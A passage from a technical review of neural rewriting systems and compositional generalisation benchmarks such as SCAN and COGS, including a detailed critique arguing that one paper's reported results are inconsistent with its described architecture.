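Both rules match and both need the B, so the layer has to choose between them. Vejendla uses the Gumbel-Sinkhorn method, which *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018) developed for problems such as sorting numbers and solving jigsaw puzzles. The method adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and exponentiates them. It then repeatedly divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum until every row and column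 adds up to one. With no noise and a temperature of 1, the value Vejendla used, each rule in the example gets 0.97 at the position it matches and 0.03 at the other.

These fractions are a soft assignment, but a rewrite either happens or doesn't, so the layer sets the largest entries to one and the rest to zero. A small change in a score usually leaves this choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training is blocked. A straight-through estimator avoids this by using the ones and zeros in the forward pass and the gradient of the soft assignment in the backward pass. The temperature must still be chosen carefully. Mena and colleagues warn that gradients vanish almost everywhere if it is too low, while a high temperature can leave the soft assignment far from any definite choice.

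Finally, the layer reads the sequence from left to right. Where it has chosen a rule, it writes the replacement and jumps past the tokens that the pattern covered. Elsewhere it copies the token and moves to the next one. In the example it writes C, jumps to position 3 and copies D, so the output is C D. The assignment had also selected the rule B D → E, which had the higher score, but that rule never runs because the layer has already jumped past B.

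### Results on three tasks

Vejendla tested a stack of four such layers with 32 rules each. The baselines were an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent design) with attention and a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. Vejendla trained all the models for 50,000 steps.

In list reversal, the model receives 10 to 30 different integers and must output them in reverse order. In string compression, it receives a string of A's, B's and C's and must remove every "ABC". The remaining task is SCAN's length split. An answer is scored as correct only if every token is right.

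| Task | LSTM | Transformer | RewriteNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal | 91.4% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| SCAN, length split | 14.8% | 17.3% | 98.7% |
| String compression | 76.2% | 88.1% | 99.5% |

The gap on SCAN is very large. The LSTM's score is close to the 13.8% that Lake and Baroni reported for their best all-round recurrent network, so at least that baseline looks normal. The transformer did best on list reversal, which requires reordering tokens but not replacing them.

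Vejendla also varied the design on SCAN. Accuracy dropped to 45.1% with four rules per layer and was 92.3% with sixteen, while 64 rules did no better than 32. Accuracy rose from 61.7% with one layer to 89.9% with two and 97.2% with eight. Removing the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced accuracy to 12.5%. Vejendla concludes that complex transformations need several simple rewriting steps, and acknowledges that the straight-through estimator can make training less stable than in a transformer.

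Vejendla examined the rule that the network applied most often to the command "walk opposite left". The rule's pattern was close to the average embedding of "opposite" and "left", and its replacement was very close to the embedding of "right". Vejendla interprets this as "opposite left → right" and presents it as clear evidence of interpretable, symbolic-like operations.

### Checking the results against the description

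The checks in this subsection are independent analysis and do not come from Vejendla or a published critique. They use only arithmetic, SCAN's grammar and the paper's description.

For SCAN, each rule replaced a two-token pattern with one token. Copying leaves the length unchanged, so no layer can make a sequence longer. Yet SCAN commands have at most nine words, and every output in the length split's test set has at least 24 actions. The layers as described would therefore get every test command wrong. Vejendla's illustration of the task also lengthens the sequence, from three words ("jump left twice") to four output tokens.

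The missing ability is central to this test. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) estimates that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase like "jump around left thrice", whose output is too long for the training set. A count from the grammar gives 3,144 of the 3,920 commands, or 80.2%. Training includes "turn around left thrice", which needs only 12 actions. To solve the test commands, a system had to extend this pattern to the other verbs and produce a long output.

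String compression used the same rule lengths, and they don't suit it either. The correct output for "ABC" alone is an empty string, but each rewrite leaves at least one token. Longer strings cause a more general problem. A rule that replaces A B with a single token also fires in A B A, which should stay unchanged, and no later layer can restore the lost position. A rule that matches B C fails in the same way on B B C, and so does any rule that matches one end of "ABC" together with a neighbouring token. This argument assumes that a rule fires whenever its two tokens match, regardless of what surrounds them.

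For list reversal, pattern and replacement were each one token long, and Vejendla writes that the network "learns to swap embeddings". To reverse 7, 3, 9, the layer must put a 9 in the first position, but a one-token rule there has access only to the 7. Positions influence each other slightly when the assignment step normalises its columns, but Vejendla describes no mechanism for moving a token from one end of the list to the other.

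The method for choosing matches has gaps too. Mena and colleagues define it for square tables, but a nine-word command gives eight possible positions for a two-token pattern, and there are 32 rules. The rows and columns of an 8-by-32 table can't all add up to one, because the total would have to be both 8 and 32. A strict one-to-one assignment would also let each rule apply only once per layer, but a string may contain "ABC" several times. If the layer picks the best rule at every position, it has nothing left to copy unless one option means "no rule", and Vejendla does not mention such an option.

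The residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which requires sequences of equal length. Vejendla doesn't explain what happens when a rewrite has changed the length, though removing the connections lowered SCAN accuracy by 86 points.

### The displayed rule and the proof

The rule "opposite left → right" is easy to read, but it conflicts with SCAN, where "walk opposite left" means two left turns before the step and "walk right" means one right turn. If the rule worked as displayed, it would turn both commands into the same string, and later layers could not translate both correctly. By a count from the grammar, 608 of the 3,920 test commands contain "opposite left". A network that replaced the phrase with "right" and then interpreted "right" correctly would fail on all of them, so its accuracy could not exceed 84.5%.

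The reported 98.7% is still possible if the replacement vector differs slightly from the embedding of "right" in a way that later layers can use. But then the label "right" omits that difference, and the explanation is plausible without being faithful. An intervention could settle this, such as setting the vector to the exact embedding of "right" and checking whether the output changes. Vejendla reports no such test and shows only one of the 128 rules.

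Vejendla also sketches a proof that a RewriteNet can approximate any rational transduction, meaning any mapping that a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out while reading a string once from left to right. The sketch assumes that each token's vector already contains the state the machine would have reached at that point, and a one-token rule then looks up the matching output. But working out the state is usually the difficult part. If the machine outputs the running parity of a string, for example, its state is the running parity, so the proof assumes that the vectors already contain the answer. The theorem also wouldn't cover reversing lists of arbitrary length, because a machine with finitely many states can't remember an arbitrarily long list.

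### Could an undescribed component explain the results?

The model seems to use something besides its rules. The rules have 49,152 parameters (4 layers × 32 rules × 3 vectors × 128 numbers), but Vejendla gives the model's total as about 0.5 million. Embeddings for SCAN's words and actions add only a few thousand, which leaves about 450,000 parameters without a stated purpose. A decoder that reads the last layer's output and writes the answer one token at a time would account for them, and it could also lengthen sequences and reverse lists.

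The reported operation count does not fit this explanation. Vejendla gives 0.12 billion operations for a batch of 64 sequences of 20 tokens, against 1.31 billion for the transformer. Pattern matching alone takes about 0.04 billion multiplications. A decoder with 450,000 parameters that processed each of the 1,280 tokens once would need about 0.58 billion more. Either Vejendla left the decoder out of the count or the missing parameters are outside the decoder.

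The parameter totals may be wrong. The layer sizes Vejendla lists for the transformer add up to about 0.9 million parameters, but the stated total is 0.5 million. The efficiency claim is also weaker than it looks. Vejendla attributes the tenfold saving to attention, where computation grows with the square of the sequence length, but at 20 tokens this quadratic part is only about 3% of the transformer's multiplications.

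If a decoder exists, the 98.7% measures the whole system's performance. The rules would still contribute something, since accuracy depends heavily on how many there are. But no reported experiment removes only the rule layers or gives the transformer's encoder the same decoder, so the result can't show that rewriting caused the improvement. The published record for Vejendla's paper lists no code, and searches up to October 2026 found no code elsewhere, no fuller version and no independent replication, so nobody outside the project can yet check the score.

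### The Neural Rewriting System, step by step

*A Neural Rewriting System to Solve Algorithmic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024) fully describes an earlier, more modest system from the University of Padua that simplifies nested formulas. The group released its code and data. A leaf formula is one whose arguments are all plain values, such as (4+5) inside (12+(3−(4+5))). The system repeatedly finds a leaf formula and replaces it with its value, until only one value remains.

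This choice of problem avoids the usual difficulties of rewriting. Exactly one rule applies to each leaf formula, and the order of replacement doesn't affect the final value. Each replacement also shortens the formula, so the process always ends. A rewriting system with these properties is called convergent. The designers therefore didn't need a learned policy for resolving conflicts between rules or a method for lengthening sequences.

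The three modules are a Selector, which finds the last leaf formula in the input, a Solver, which computes its value, and a Combiner, which replaces the formula with that value. The arithmetic task takes results modulo 100, so in ((52×57)+(−74+77)), one of the designers' own examples, 52 × 57 = 2,964 becomes 64.

| Pass | Selector picks | Solver returns | Combiner writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−74+77) | 3 | ((52×57)+3) |
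| 2 | (52×57) | 64 | (64+3) |
| 3 | (64+3) | 67 | 67 |
| 4 | 67 | end symbol | nothing; the answer is 67 |

The Selector and the Solver are transformers that produce their output token by token. They were trained separately, each on correct inputs. The Combiner uses a convolution but is not trained. It slides the Selector's output along the formula as a template to find the matching place, then substitutes the value by a fixed procedure.

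The Selector writes out the leaf formula from scratch and can make copying mistakes, so the system samples many candidates and computes a confidence and an agreement score for each. The confidence is the product of the probabilities of the candidate's tokens. The agreement score is the fraction of the candidate that exactly matches the formula at the position where it fits best. The system uses the candidate with the highest confidence among those with an agreement score of 1, and if there are none it stops and reports a failure. If the Selector had written (−74+71) in the first pass, the agreement score would have been below 1 and the system would have discarded the candidate. The score detects only copying mistakes, so if the Solver returned 54 for 52×57, the system would continue with the wrong value.

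The Selector also differs from a standard transformer in ways that suit long inputs. Each token in its encoder can attend only to its close neighbours. The Selector numbers token positions with a random increasing series from a large range, instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A short training formula might have positions 4, 19 and 87, for example, so the model trains on high position numbers before it has to process long formulas. For formulas longer than 125 or 150 tokens, depending on the task, the system also tries versions with different amounts cut off the beginning and keeps the result with the highest confidence.

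Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, added a faster version called FastNRS. Its Selector only labels each token of the formula as part of a leaf formula or not, so it can mark several leaf formulas at once. In the example, it would mark both (52×57) and (−74+77), and one pass would produce (64+3). Ordinary program code then makes each replacement if the Solver's confidence is above a fixed threshold.

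### Training on shallow formulas, testing on deep ones

Petruzzellis and colleagues used four kinds of formula: logic, operations on lists of digits (a version of the ListOps benchmark), arithmetic, and simple algebra. They trained the Selector on formulas with one to three levels of nesting. The test sets had 100 formulas per level, up to level 12 in logic. For the other three domains, the test set sizes imply a maximum of level 6.

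Petruzzellis and colleagues compared the system with three others. The first was the Neural Data Router (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), a transformer with two changes. A copy gate lets a position pass its vector on unchanged until it is needed, and geometric attention favours the nearest match. Csordás and colleagues reported perfect length generalisation on one algorithmic task and near-perfect accuracy on simple arithmetic and a ListOps variant. The other two were large language models from OpenAI. Petruzzellis and colleagues call one GPT-4o in some places and GPT-4 in others. They had it reason step by step and took the most common of ten answers. The other was o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to produce long chains of reasoning.

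The results appear as graphs without exact figures. On formulas deeper than those in training, the Neural Data Router's accuracy fell much more sharply than that of either rewriting system. In logic, both rewriting systems remained highly accurate up to level 12. The GPT-4 model did poorly on the other three domains. On arithmetic and algebra, o1-preview was more accurate than the original rewriting system at some intermediate depths but less accurate on the hardest formulas. OpenAI has since replaced both language models, so these comparisons don't apply to current ones.

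The comparison with the Neural Data Router is confounded because the rewriting systems had much more supervision. According to the training set-up, the router was trained on complete formulas and their final values. The Selector's training data also included the intermediate formulas and marked the next leaf to solve, and the Solver was trained on individual leaf formulas. The router also had a harder task here than in its original tests, which used single-digit numbers and deeper training formulas. Its poor results may therefore reflect the lack of intermediate steps in its training data as much as the lack of a rewriting procedure. Zhou and colleagues' PARITY experiments showed that such steps can make a large difference to an ordinary transformer.

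The levels used for testing weren't entirely new either. Petruzzellis and colleagues chose among versions of the Selector by their accuracy on separate formulas of levels 4 to 6, so those levels influenced the design, though not the networks' weights. They tuned the router in the same way, so this doesn't favour either system. But only the logic results, from level 7 onwards, test depths that played no part in development.

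An experiment on the width of the attention window gives cleaner evidence about inductive bias. Petruzzellis and colleagues trained FastNRS Selectors that differed only in how many neighbours each token could attend to. All of them did equally well on the training data and on new formulas of the same depth. On deeper formulas, accuracy fell steadily as the window grew, and the best window included one neighbour on each side. The training data and the task were identical, so the window width must have caused the difference.

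A narrow attention window is enough for the arithmetic Selector because leaf formulas are short. The Selector has four layers, and each layer lets information travel one token further in each direction, so its decision about a token can depend on at most nine tokens of the formula. A leaf formula such as (52×57) takes up five. For this Selector, a very deep formula is mostly a longer series of nine-token stretches like those in its training data. The built-in limit on attention helps the Selector handle deeper formulas, but it doesn't make its weights any easier to read.

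### Errors, speed and what an auditor can see

Because the steps are separate, Petruzzellis and colleagues could trace each wrong answer to a module. They counted three types of error: the Selector's output did not occur in the formula, it occurred but was not a valid leaf formula, or the Solver returned the wrong value. Most of the original Selector's errors were of the first type, copying mistakes. FastNRS can't make these because it only marks tokens already in the formula, which explains why it did better on deeply nested arithmetic. Invalid leaf formulas were rare in both systems.

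Training a single model on all four domains together left the original system's accuracy unchanged or improved it, with fewer copying mistakes in arithmetic. In FastNRS, it reduced the Solver's errors on lists and algebra but increased them on arithmetic. An accuracy score alone would have shown that arithmetic got worse, but not which module was responsible.

The original system is slow because it solves one leaf formula per pass and samples many candidates each time. On a single graphics processor, the four-domain model took 51 hours and 48 minutes to process the 3,000 test formulas, or about a minute each. FastNRS took 3 minutes and 42 seconds, which is about 840 times faster. On logic alone, it was only about 27 times faster. The Neural Data Router was faster still, taking 13 to 25 seconds per domain.

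Both rewriting systems write out every intermediate formula. Each pass receives only the formula that the previous pass wrote, so the written record contains all the information carried from one pass to the next. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can check this record line by line.

Within a pass, the system is as opaque as any transformer. The Solver has no list of rules to inspect, because the knowledge that 4+5 makes 9 is spread over its weights. An auditor could still test it exhaustively in some domains. In arithmetic, two numbers between −99 and 99 and three operations give 199 × 199 × 3 = 118,803 leaf formulas, few enough to run them all and compare the answers. This would check the Solver on every valid input, but it would not explain how the Solver works or test the Selector.

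No network learned the loop of selecting, solving and replacing, which is the part of the system that a person can state most easily. Petruzzellis and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their system learns which pieces to replace and what to replace them with, but it can't infer the procedure from data, and its rules must act on neighbouring tokens. The results show that networks can reliably carry out a rewriting procedure on deeper formulas when designers supply the procedure and label the steps. SCAN lies outside the class of problems they defined because it requires expanding commands such as "jump thrice", and their rules can only shorten a sequence.

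## Benchmark experiments that add grammar or structure

Petruzzellis and colleagues labelled the intermediate steps in their training data, but most datasets contain only inputs and final outputs. Several groups have tried to give networks enough structure to find the steps without such labels. This has produced very large gains on SCAN and similar benchmarks, but much weaker results on ordinary language. It is less clear how much of the gain would remain on data that fits the structure less closely.

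### Attention on a simple rewriting task

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, designed a task that a literal rewriting rule would solve for inputs of any length. Each of the 40 input symbols has its own set of output symbols, and the model must replace every input symbol with three symbols from its set. In a small version, A B might become a₂ a₃ a₁ b₃ b₁ b₂. Any order within a group of three counts as correct, so the model can't succeed by memorising.

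Researchers trained a small LSTM with attention on 100,000 inputs of five to ten symbols, none of which contained the same symbol twice. They repeated the training 50 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial weights and the order of the examples. Every run scored above 99.7% on new inputs of the same kind. On inputs of 11 to 15 symbols, the average was 32.09%, and individual runs ranged from 0.15% to 97.60%. The run that scored 97.60% had the lowest score of the 50 on inputs with repeated symbols (45.70%). No run did well on every kind of unusual input, and the ordinary test scores did not indicate these differences.

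Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, suspected that such networks fail because they attend to the wrong places. They kept the architecture and added a term to the training loss:

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ −*a*(*i*, *t*) log *â*(*i*, *t*), summed over inputs *i* and outputs *t*.

Here *T* is the number of output tokens and *â*(*i*, *t*) is the attention weight on input *i* when the network writes output *t*. The target *a*(*i*, *t*) is 1 for the input that the network should attend to and 0 for the rest. The penalty for one output is 0.69 if the right input gets half the attention, and close to zero if that input gets nearly all the attention. For symbol rewriting, the network should attend to the first input when it writes the first three outputs, to the second input for the next three, and so on. Guided networks were more accurate on all the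 test sets and varied less between runs, though they did not solve the task completely.

The results were clearer on a task that chains lookup tables. The input "001 t2 t1" means "look up 001 in table t2, then look up the result in table t1", and the network must write out every step. Unguided networks never averaged more than 30% accuracy on the withheld data. Guided networks were nearly perfect on new inputs to familiar pairs of tables and also did well on pairs that never occurred together in training. But their accuracy dropped quickly on longer chains, where their attention became more diffuse.

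When Hupkes and colleagues supplied the correct attention pattern directly, the networks were almost always perfect, even on very long chains, so the main difficulty was choosing where to attend. Forcing the attention to be sparse without specifying its targets did not produce similar improvements, which suggests that discreteness alone is not enough. Attentive guidance requires knowing the right target for every output, which Hupkes and colleagues call a strong limitation.

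### A network that operates a stack machine

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, avoid the need for such labels by changing what the network produces. Their network writes instructions for a small symbolic machine, and the machine builds the output. The machine has a memory and a stack of frames that hold words or pieces of output. It has seven instructions:

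- SHIFT moves the next input word into the top frame.
- REDUCE replaces the contents of the top frame with output tokens, such as "jump" with JUMP.
- PUSH opens a new frame. POP closes the top frame and adds its contents to the one below.
- CONCAT_M and CONCAT_S join chosen pieces from the top frame and the memory, in any order and with repeats. The first puts the result in the memory and the second puts it in the top frame.
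- FINAL stops the machine and returns the top frame.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the top frame contains JUMP and the unprocessed word "around", and the memory contains RTURN. These items are numbered 0, 1 and 2, in that order. The instruction CONCAT_M [2, 0] joins RTURN and JUMP, stores the result in the memory, and leaves "around" in the top frame. Another concatenation joins four copies of this sequence to give the eight actions for "jump around right".

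The instructions are fixed, and the network learns which one to issue next, which tokens REDUCE should write, and which pieces to join. It chooses an instruction using encodings of the next word, the top two frames and the memory. As a result, much of a long command does not directly affect the choice.

The network does not have to use the machine this way. It could SHIFT the whole command into one frame and REDUCE it to the whole answer, which would make it an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model. Chen and colleagues discourage this during training by presenting short commands first and searching, for each command, for a series of instructions that gives the right answer while REDUCE writes at most two tokens at a time.

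The search can also reach the right answer through incorrect rules. The command "walk after jump" should produce JUMP WALK. A faulty series could translate "walk" as JUMP and "jump" as WALK, then keep the input order, and the two errors would cancel out. To avoid this, the training procedure saves the rules it found in earlier lessons and favours solutions consistent with them.

The system scored 100% on four SCAN splits (random, length, "jump" and "around right") in all five runs. An LSTM with a differentiable stack, but no symbolic instructions for joining sequences, scored 17.0% on the length split and 0% on "jump", so adding a stack to a network was not enough. However, one peer reviewer asked whether this baseline was fair, since it could not remove several items from the stack at once.

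### The order of the rules

A more informative experiment removed the grouping of words into categories from Chen and colleagues' system. During training, the full system compares the series of instructions for different commands. If two commands need the same instructions with different arguments, it puts the words in matching positions into the same category, and the network learns to choose instructions by category. On SCAN, it grouped "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice", and "and" with "after".

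In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), several reviewers of *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* asked whether the system needed these categories. Without the categories, it reached 100% on the length split in two of five runs, but about 20% in the other three.

Chen and colleagues traced the failures to the order in which the network applied its rules. For "jump around right thrice", a failing network applied "thrice" to "right" first. This gave three turns and a jump, which "around" then repeated four times, giving 16 actions instead of 24. The network had learned the correct rule for each word, and it could still reach perfect training accuracy while applying the rules in the wrong order. The same precedence problem arises with A B → C and B D → E, where the list of rules alone does not determine the output.

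SCAN's grammar provides an independent check on this explanation. In the length test, 80.2% of commands contain an "around … thrice" phrase too long for the training set. A system that failed on exactly those commands would score 19.8%, close to the reported figure.

The ablation also matters for auditing. Chen and colleagues can extract the rules their system learned. For REDUCE on SCAN, there should be eight, such as "jump" → JUMP and "turn left" → LTURN. They would presumably look the same in a successful run and a failed one, because other parts of the network determine the order in which they are applied. An auditor would also have to inspect the rules for choosing instructions and their arguments, or test the system on long commands.

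### A grammar learned from examples

Kim (2021), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars*, uses a quasi-synchronous grammar. The model assumes that the input and the output can each be divided into a tree of nested phrases, and that every phrase in the output comes from some phrase in the input. The grammar is called "quasi-synchronous" because the two trees may differ in shape. The model learns both trees and the rules that connect them from only pairs of inputs and outputs.

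One of the test commands in the "jump" split is "run left twice after jump right twice". Each rule replaces a labelled input phrase with one or two smaller tasks. Labels such as N1 and N4 acquire meaning only during training.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| N0[whole command] → N2[after jump right twice] N1[run left twice] | Puts the second instruction first |
| N2[after jump right twice] → N4[jump right] N4[jump right] | Makes two copies |
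| N1[run left twice] → N4[run left] N4[run left] | Makes two copies |
| N4[jump right] → P0[right] P0[jump] | Puts the turn before the action |
| N4[run left] → P0[left] P0[run] | Puts the turn before the action |
| P0[right] → RTURN, P0[jump] → JUMP, P0[left] → LTURN, P0[run] → RUN | Translates single words |

The result, RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP LTURN RUN LTURN RUN, is correct. No rule can produce more than two parts, so "thrice" takes two steps. For "look right thrice", the label N1 produces one copy of "look right" and passes the same phrase to the label N8, which produces the other two.

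A table with a separate probability for each phrase would not help with new phrases, so a neural network calculates the probabilities. It represents label *A* combined with phrase *i* by a vector *e*(*A*, *i*), which is the sum of a learned vector for the label and a vector computed from the phrase. The probability of a rule that replaces *A*[*i*] with *B*[*j*] *C*[*k*] is proportional to

exp( *f*₁(*e*(*A*, *i*)) · ( *f*₂(*e*(*B*, *j*)) + *f*₃(*e*(*C*, *k*)) ) ),

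where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are small networks. If "jump right" and "walk right" have similar vectors, then a rule learned for one is also likely for the other. The rules are therefore easy to read, but the reason for their probabilities is not.

Training increases the probability of the correct output, summed over all the ways of deriving it. For a given input tree, an exact algorithm computes this sum in time proportional to *S*³*T*³, where *S* and *T* are the input and output lengths, so doubling both lengths multiplies the running time by 64.

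| System | Built-in structure | Random | "jump" | "around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | None of the kinds below | 99.7–99.8% | 0.08–1.7% | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Transformer | Dense attention | – | 1.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| LSTM with a stack | Differentiable stack | 100% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven symbolic instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
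| Kim | Grammar over paired trees | 96.9% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 95.7% |

Chen et al. and Kim took most of the baseline scores from earlier papers, and they report slightly different figures for the recurrent network. The systems also differ in much more than their built-in structure, so the table is weaker evidence about the effect of that structure than the experiment without categories. Vejendla's 98.7% for RewriteNets on the length split would fall between the last two rows if it could be trusted.

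Kim's grammar is the only system in the table that makes noticeable errors on the random split, where it does worse than a plain recurrent network. But its accuracy hardly changes between splits, so most of its errors probably don't come from unfamiliar lengths or combinations. Kim read the derivations and found that some of the errors came from dividing "*x* and *y*" into two copies of *x*. Forbidding this division when the model generated its answers raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, without changing the learned weights. This is direct evidence that a readable intermediate structure can help someone find and repair a fault, although here that person was the system's designer.

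### COGS and new sentence structures

SCAN has no recursion and very few words. *COGS* (2020), a benchmark by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, is closer to natural language. The model must translate synthetic English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that represent the sentences' meanings. The test set differs systematically from the training set.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) sorts 21 types of difference into two main classes. In lexical generalisation, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. The model can handle this by learning fixed templates and filling them with different words. In structural generalisation, the sentence structure itself is new. For example, a model might see "the cake on the plate" only as an object, as in "Emma ate the cake on the plate", and then have to interpret "The cake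 on the plate burned". Other structural tests nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence does.

Success with new words in old templates is therefore weak evidence that a model can build new structures. The original experiments tested a transformer and two kinds of LSTM, all standard designs without a built-in grammar. *COGS* reports that structural generalisation was harder than lexical generalisation, and suggests that better results would require a stronger structural bias. It also notes that rule-based systems for this task generalise compositionally by design. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* concludes that compositional generalisation requires a parser that works out the meaning of a sentence by combining the meanings of its phrases. Such a parser needs no new template for a familiar phrase in a new position.

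This conclusion depends on what the benchmark measures. A model may correctly combine the meanings of a sentence's parts but fail to reproduce the specific notation of the logical form. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of this notation that greatly affect scores. It acknowledges that almost no models of its time made progress on some of the structural tests, which looks like strong evidence against them. But a low score on the original benchmark may reflect difficulty with the notation as well as with interpreting the sentence, and a parser designed around logical forms could have an advantage in both.

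### From synthetic commands to ordinary language

Kim also tested the grammar on naturally occurring sentences. In one set of tasks, the models rewrote English sentences from a newspaper corpus, for example from active to passive. Each task had between 696 and 2,808 examples. The baseline was a sequence-to-sequence network that could copy single words from the input, whereas the grammar could copy whole phrases.

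BLEU-4 scores an output from 0 to 1 by how much of it, in sequences of up to four words, also occurs in a reference answer. The grammar scored 0.662 against 0.598 for changing active sentences to passive, 0.316 against 0.119 for emphasising an adjective, and 0.319 against 0.214 for emphasising a verb. Grammatical structure seems to have helped with these small datasets, but Kim observed that the generated sentences were often ungrammatical.

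Results were worse for English-to-French translation. The training set had 6,073 sentence pairs, including 1,000 copies of "i am daxy", in which the invented adjective was translated as "daxiste". One test used ordinary sentences, and another used eight new sentences containing "daxy".

| System | BLEU, ordinary sentences (0–100) | Accuracy on "daxy" |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 25.1 | 12.5% |
| Tuned transformer | 30.4 | 100% |
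| Kim's grammar | 23.5 | 100% |
| Kim's grammar, with word vectors that depend on the whole sentence | 26.8 | 75% |

The transformer had the best score on ordinary sentences and made no errors on the new combinations, so the grammar had no advantage on either test. With only eight "daxy" sentences, one error changes the score by 12.5 points. Kim nevertheless called the translation results largely negative and wrote that a well-tuned transformer had "thoroughly steamrolled" the grammar. On realistic translation datasets with longer sentences, the grammar model ran out of memory on a single example, even with four large graphics processors.

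The last row of the table shows a conflict between flexibility and readability. Giving each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence improved ordinary translation but led to poor results on SCAN's compositional splits. It also let words outside a phrase affect the output for that phrase, so the displayed link between an input phrase and an output phrase was no longer a complete explanation.

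NQG-T5, a hybrid system that Shaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines a grammar with the pretrained sequence-to-sequence transformer T5. As Kim describes it, the system derives the grammar from the training data, uses it on any input that the grammar can parse, and passes all other inputs to T5. NQG-T5 scored 100% on SCAN's length split, where T5 alone scored 14.4%. The grammar must therefore have handled nearly all of the test commands, so the score does not measure how well the two parts work together.

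On natural language, the benefit of such a hybrid depends on how many sentences the grammar can parse. Suppose, for illustration, that a grammar covers 20% of the inputs and is right on 95% of them, while the neural model is right on 70% of both the covered and the uncovered inputs. The hybrid's accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, only five points better than the neural model alone. A very precise grammar may therefore add little if it covers few inputs. Auditors would also have a readable derivation for only the 20% of inputs that the grammar handled.

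### Did the designers build in the answer?

A common objection to structured models is that their designers already knew the form of the benchmark's hidden grammar. Kim makes this point about SCAN, noting that many systems with near-perfect scores use knowledge specific to the dataset and can't easily be applied elsewhere.

The clearest example is the rule synthesiser in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, a network that proposes a complete set of rules for the examples it receives. It trained on tasks from randomly generated grammars in a format close to SCAN's, with four to nine rules for single words and three to seven for combining phrases. It solves every SCAN split when it can propose many grammars and keep one that fits the examples. Without this search, it scores 0% on the length split. The search helps because the correct grammar lies within a small space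 that the designers chose.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection by testing their stack machine in three other domains:

- With 14 training examples of invented words for sequences of coloured circles, it scored 100%. A plain sequence-to-sequence model scored 2.5%, and people scored 84.3%.
- After training on parsing examples with an average length of about ten tokens, it was perfect on inputs of 5,000 tokens, where the plain model scored 0%.
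- On the "daxy" sentences, all five runs gave acceptable translations. Three of them scored only 62.5% by exact match, because French has two common translations of "you are" and the test accepts one.

These results make it unlikely that the system works only on SCAN, but they don't show that its structure is neutral. One NeurIPS reviewer objected to the claim that the system makes no assumptions about the format of the grammar, since the kinds of equivalence it can detect limit the kinds of generalisation it can achieve. The reviewer also noted that all the test domains were synthetic. The meta-reviewer was more favourable and praised the system for providing an inductive bias "without hardcoding too much knowledge". Both assessments can be right, because a bias can be broad enough for several artificial grammars and still be too narrow for ordinary text.

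Chen and colleagues reply that ordinary language benchmarks usually draw their training and test data from the same distribution, and so don't measure compositional generalisation. This is a good reason to use synthetic tests, but it leaves open whether the system can handle ordinary language at all. Kim tried to run the system on the full translation task with code that Chen and colleagues provided, but the code and settings were tailored to SCAN, and Kim could not get sensible results. The settings, rather than the method, may have caused this.

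Kim's grammar has had the more demanding test, and it also needed adjustments. On SCAN, Kim required the phrases in each rule to follow the hierarchy of the input, and found this constraint crucial for the compositional splits. The translation experiments used a stricter version of the constraint and more labels. The grammar also can't generate a single-token output, so when "jump" → JUMP was the only training example with that verb, Kim replaced it with "jump jump" → JUMP JUMP.

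Some such adjustment is normal, and the transformer in the translation experiment also needed tuning. But the results across datasets support a narrower claim than the SCAN scores alone do. Built-in grammar helped most where a compact set of rules had generated the data, helped somewhat in small rewriting tasks, and did not help in translation. Kim reached much the same view, and suggested that grammars might be more useful for making models controllable or for generating training data for more flexible ones.

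## Benchmark experiments that improve generalisation without built-in rules

Many of the transformers that lost to structured systems on SCAN and similar benchmarks were poorly tuned, unlike the one that beat Kim's grammar at translation. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that researchers had typically trained these baselines with default settings from other tasks, such as machine translation. Built-in rules look better against a weak baseline, so the case for them depends on how well an ordinary network can do. Researchers have since improved ordinary networks a great deal by changing their training settings, training data, size, or input and output text.

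### Better settings for the same transformer

Csordás and colleagues retrained transformers on five benchmarks, including SCAN, COGS, CFQ and PCFG. In CFQ, the model translates English questions into database queries. In PCFG, it applies operations to lists. For example, given "reverse copy" followed by a list, it should output the list in reverse order.

| Test | Earlier transformer | Best transformer of Csordás and colleagues |
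|---|---|---|
| SCAN, training outputs of up to 22 actions (the original length split) | 0% | 20% |
| SCAN, training outputs of up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66% | 81% |
| CFQ, new combinations (average of three splits) | 19% | 20% |

On COGS, much of the gain came from training for longer. The original experimenters used early stopping, which ends training once results on held-out examples stop improving. Their held-out examples came from the same distribution as the training data, and any reasonable model soon gets nearly all of these right, so training ended while accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. The original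 set-up was also unstable, and a different random seed reduced its accuracy to 2.5%.

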